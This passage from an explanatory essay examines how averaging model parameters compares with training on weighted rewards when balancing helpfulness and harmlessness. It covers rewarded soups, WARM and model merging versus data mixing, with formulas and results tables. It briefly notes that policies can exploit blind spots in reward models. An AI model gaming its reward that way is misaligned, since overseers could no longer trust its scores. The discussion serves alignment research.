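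The straight-line hypothesis is even less friendly to the novelist's original partial answer. If one parent always gives the full answer and the other always refuses, the hypothesis requires the averaged policy's two scores to add up to at least 1. A policy that always gives the partial answer has scores of 0.4 and 0.4, which add up to 0.8. So where the hypothesis holds for this prompt, no average of these two parents can reliably give the partial answer. (Rame and colleagues measure averages over many prompts, so a policy could fall short on this one and make up the difference elsewhere.)

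### When averaging parameters equals adding scores

There is a case in which weight interpolation and a weighted sum of rewards give the same policy. Suppose the network chooses among whole responses, and each response's logit, the number that the network turns into a probability, is linear in the parameters that training changes. Averaging the parameters then averages the logits. If each parent is the best policy for its own reward under the drift penalty, the closed form gives

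$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\left[(1-\lambda)\,h(x,y)+\lambda\,s(x,y)\right]/\beta}$$

where h and s are the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. This is exactly the best policy for a weighted sum with w = 1 − λ, so the convex-hull limit carries over in full.

For the novelist's three answers, with β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, each parent gives the partial answer about 0.25% of the time. Choosing a parent at random for each request would keep the rate at 0.25%. Averaging their parameters equally raises it to 16%, because each of the other two answers has a probability far below 0.25% under one of the parents. Training on the equal-weight sum also gives 16%. The averaged policy scores about 0.48 on each criterion, slightly below the straight line, so the straight-line hypothesis fails here. If the partial answer were worth (0.6, 0.6), the averaged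 policy would give it 58% of the time and score 0.56, above the line.

Real language models only approximate this case, because they choose one token at a time and their logits are not linear in their parameters. Rame and colleagues prove that averaging parameters is close to averaging predictions when the parent models' parameters are close together, so the approximation should be best after light fine-tuning. When the parents are further apart, the averaged policy could give more or fewer partial answers than any weighted sum would produce. The convex-hull limit no longer constrains it, but no theorem guarantees that averaging will produce the good compromises.

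In the final selection step, a developer can also choose λ by any test, including a non-linear one such as the smaller of each response's two scores, but can only pick the best policy on the curve. In the example with linear logits, that test would pick λ = 0.5, where the partial answer appears 16% of the time, compared with 96% if the model had been trained directly on the smaller score.

### How the averaged policies performed

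For their main language experiments, Rame and colleagues used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise text. One reward model focused on completeness and the other on factual accuracy. They compared the averaged policies with policies trained on weighted sums of the two rewards, and measured the area between each method's curve of scores and an ideal point, so a smaller number is better:

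| Texts summarised | Averaged parameters | Trained on weighted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |

Averaging was about 8% worse on news and 1% better on Reddit posts, which is a good result for a method that needs only two training runs. This comparison cannot show that averaging finds compromises that weighted sums miss, because the policies averaging was compared with were trained on weighted sums. The true Pareto front is unknown, as the paper acknowledges.

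The paper includes some evidence about rewards that are not weighted sums. In an image-captioning experiment, the researchers trained one network on BLEU1, which measures how many of a caption's words appear in reference captions, and another on ROUGE, which measures how much of the references a caption covers. They then scored the averaged networks on other captioning metrics that cannot be written as weighted sums of BLEU1 and ROUGE. Some averaged networks beat both original networks on those metrics too. However, those metrics also compare captions with reference texts, and beating the two original networks is much easier than beating a network trained on the metric itself.

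Helpfulness and harmlessness are a harder case for weight averaging because they often conflict. Rame and colleagues found that averaging compared best with training on weighted rewards when the two rewards were similar. It did worse in an image-generation test that added a reward for detecting unsafe images, which conflicted with image quality. They expect weaker results from directly opposed rewards, partly because training moves the separate models' parameters further apart.

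Their theory also supports this. It bounds the loss when the two scores fall off at different rates in different directions. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rates. If each parent scores 1 on its own criterion and 0 on the other, the best averaged policy loses at most 0.03 on an equal-weight sum when M is 2, and at most 0.17 when M is 10. This loss arises because a single λ sets the compromise for every parameter, although the best compromise may differ between parameters. It is unrelated to the convex-hull limit.

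Whether averaging parameters works better than averaging outputs depends on the task. *Rewarded soups* found that averaging two captioning networks' predictions worked better but took twice as much computation to run. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) argues for averaging parameters in models that generate motion, because a straight path through parameter space produces an outward-curving path in rewards.

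### Averaging reward models

Developers can average reward models in the same way, and here it is easier to see when the result is a weighted sum. If the helpfulness and harmlessness models share all their features φ and differ only in the last layer's coefficients, a₁ and a₂, averaging the parameters gives

$$\tfrac12(a_1+a_2)\cdot\phi=\tfrac12\,a_1\cdot\phi+\tfrac12\,a_2\cdot\phi$$

which is the equal-weight sum of the two scores. The convex-hull limit applies without any approximation.

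If training changed the features as well, and the features average along with the parameters, the result is

$$\tfrac14\left(a_1\cdot\phi_1+a_2\cdot\phi_2\right)+\tfrac14\left(a_1\cdot\phi_2+a_2\cdot\phi_1\right)$$

The first bracket holds the two original scores. The second applies each model's coefficients to the other model's features, which can change the ranking. Suppose each model has two features and bases its score on the one that the other model ignores. The original scores contribute 0.25 for the full answer, 0.25 for the refusal and 0.2 for the partial answer. If both ignored features happen to equal 0.2 for the partial answer and 0 for the others, the second bracket adds 0.1 to the partial answer, which then wins with 0.3.

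An average of two reward models can avoid the limit, but in this example it does so by luck. A feature that a model ignores has no effect on its predictions, so training on comparisons did not push that feature to favour the partial answer. Different values could just as easily have put the partial answer further behind.

The best-known use of weight averaging, *WARM* (weight averaged reward models; Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), combines models trained for the same objective rather than different ones. It fine-tunes several reward models on the same comparisons, varying details such as the learning rate and the order of the data, then averages their parameters to get one model that is harder for a policy to exploit. In the paper's summarisation experiments, averaging the parameters and averaging the models' scores gave similar accuracy on new comparisons, which fits the theory that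 the two are nearly equivalent when the networks' parameters are close together.

The two methods differed when the researchers deliberately swapped a quarter of the training labels. The model with averaged parameters reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the averaged scores did, and it was more accurate on summaries unlike those in the training data. The researchers explain this with a simplified two-layer network. If a fraction p of the training runs learn a feature, averaging the scores gives that feature a weight of p, while averaging the parameters gives it p², because both the feature and its coefficient shrink. A feature that every run learns keeps its full weight, but one that a tenth of them learn gets a weight of 0.01 when parameters are averaged, compared with 0.1 when scores are.

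If the same reasoning holds for one helpfulness model and one harmlessness model, a feature that only one of them learned would get a quarter of its original weight, compared with half if their scores were averaged. For example, if only the harmlessness model had learned to recognise a workable robbery plan, averaging the parameters would weaken that signal more than averaging the scores would. A feature that both models had learned but scored in opposite directions, such as whether the response complies, would cancel out either way. Ramé and colleagues did not test averaging a helpfulness model with a harmlessness model. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that even when the method is used for its intended purpose, weight-averaged reward models still have blind spots that a policy can exploit.

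### Mixing the data or merging the models

*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly comparing one model trained on all the data with a merge of separately trained models. It studies policies trained by direct preference optimisation, not reward models. But such a policy encodes a single reward, so training it on pooled comparisons is a reasonable stand-in for training a single reward model on them.

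They used ten preference datasets covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. For the pooled design, they trained one policy on a mixture of all the data, selected in one of three ways. For the merged design, they trained five policies on different parts of the data and combined the parameters in 13 ways, some of them plain or tuned averages and others non-linear. Their own method, RESM, breaks each layer's changes into components, reduces the overlap between components from different policies, and gives more weight to the changes it rates as significant.

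The table gives the main results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The overall gain averages the percentage improvements in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the last column gives the same figure for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model:

| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safety | Avoiding needless refusals | Overall gain | Overall gain, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | n/a | n/a |
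| Best data mixture | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 10.2% | 1.5% |
| Plain average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Rewarded soup | 59.9 | 57.6 | 90.9 | 50.1 | 9.6% | −0.2% |
| RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 | 15.0% | 3.4% |

Yang and colleagues' conclusion that merging is superior to mixing data holds for their best merging methods, but only four of the 13 beat the best data mixture on either model. The two linear averages in the table did worse than that mixture on both models.

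The overall gain is also a poor measure of the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. The harmlessness score is the average of two tests. The first measures safety, and the second measures whether the model answers harmless requests that look dangerous, which most people would call helpfulness. On Llama 3, RESM's large gain in harmlessness came entirely from the second test, while its safety score fell slightly. On Mistral, both scores improved.

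The pooled design's advantage over linear averaging mildly supports the claim about single reward models, but the convex-hull limit probably doesn't explain that advantage. The helpfulness tests mostly cover mathematics, coding and general knowledge, where a good answer rarely does harm. None of the tests checks whether a model gives a good partial answer when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. The data-mixing methods also filter out conflicting samples, which may remove some of the comparisons a model would need to learn a trade-off. The gap between plain averaging and RESM suggests that linear averaging performs worse when the policies' parameter changes interfere with each other, which is a different problem from a weighted sum being unable to select a compromise.
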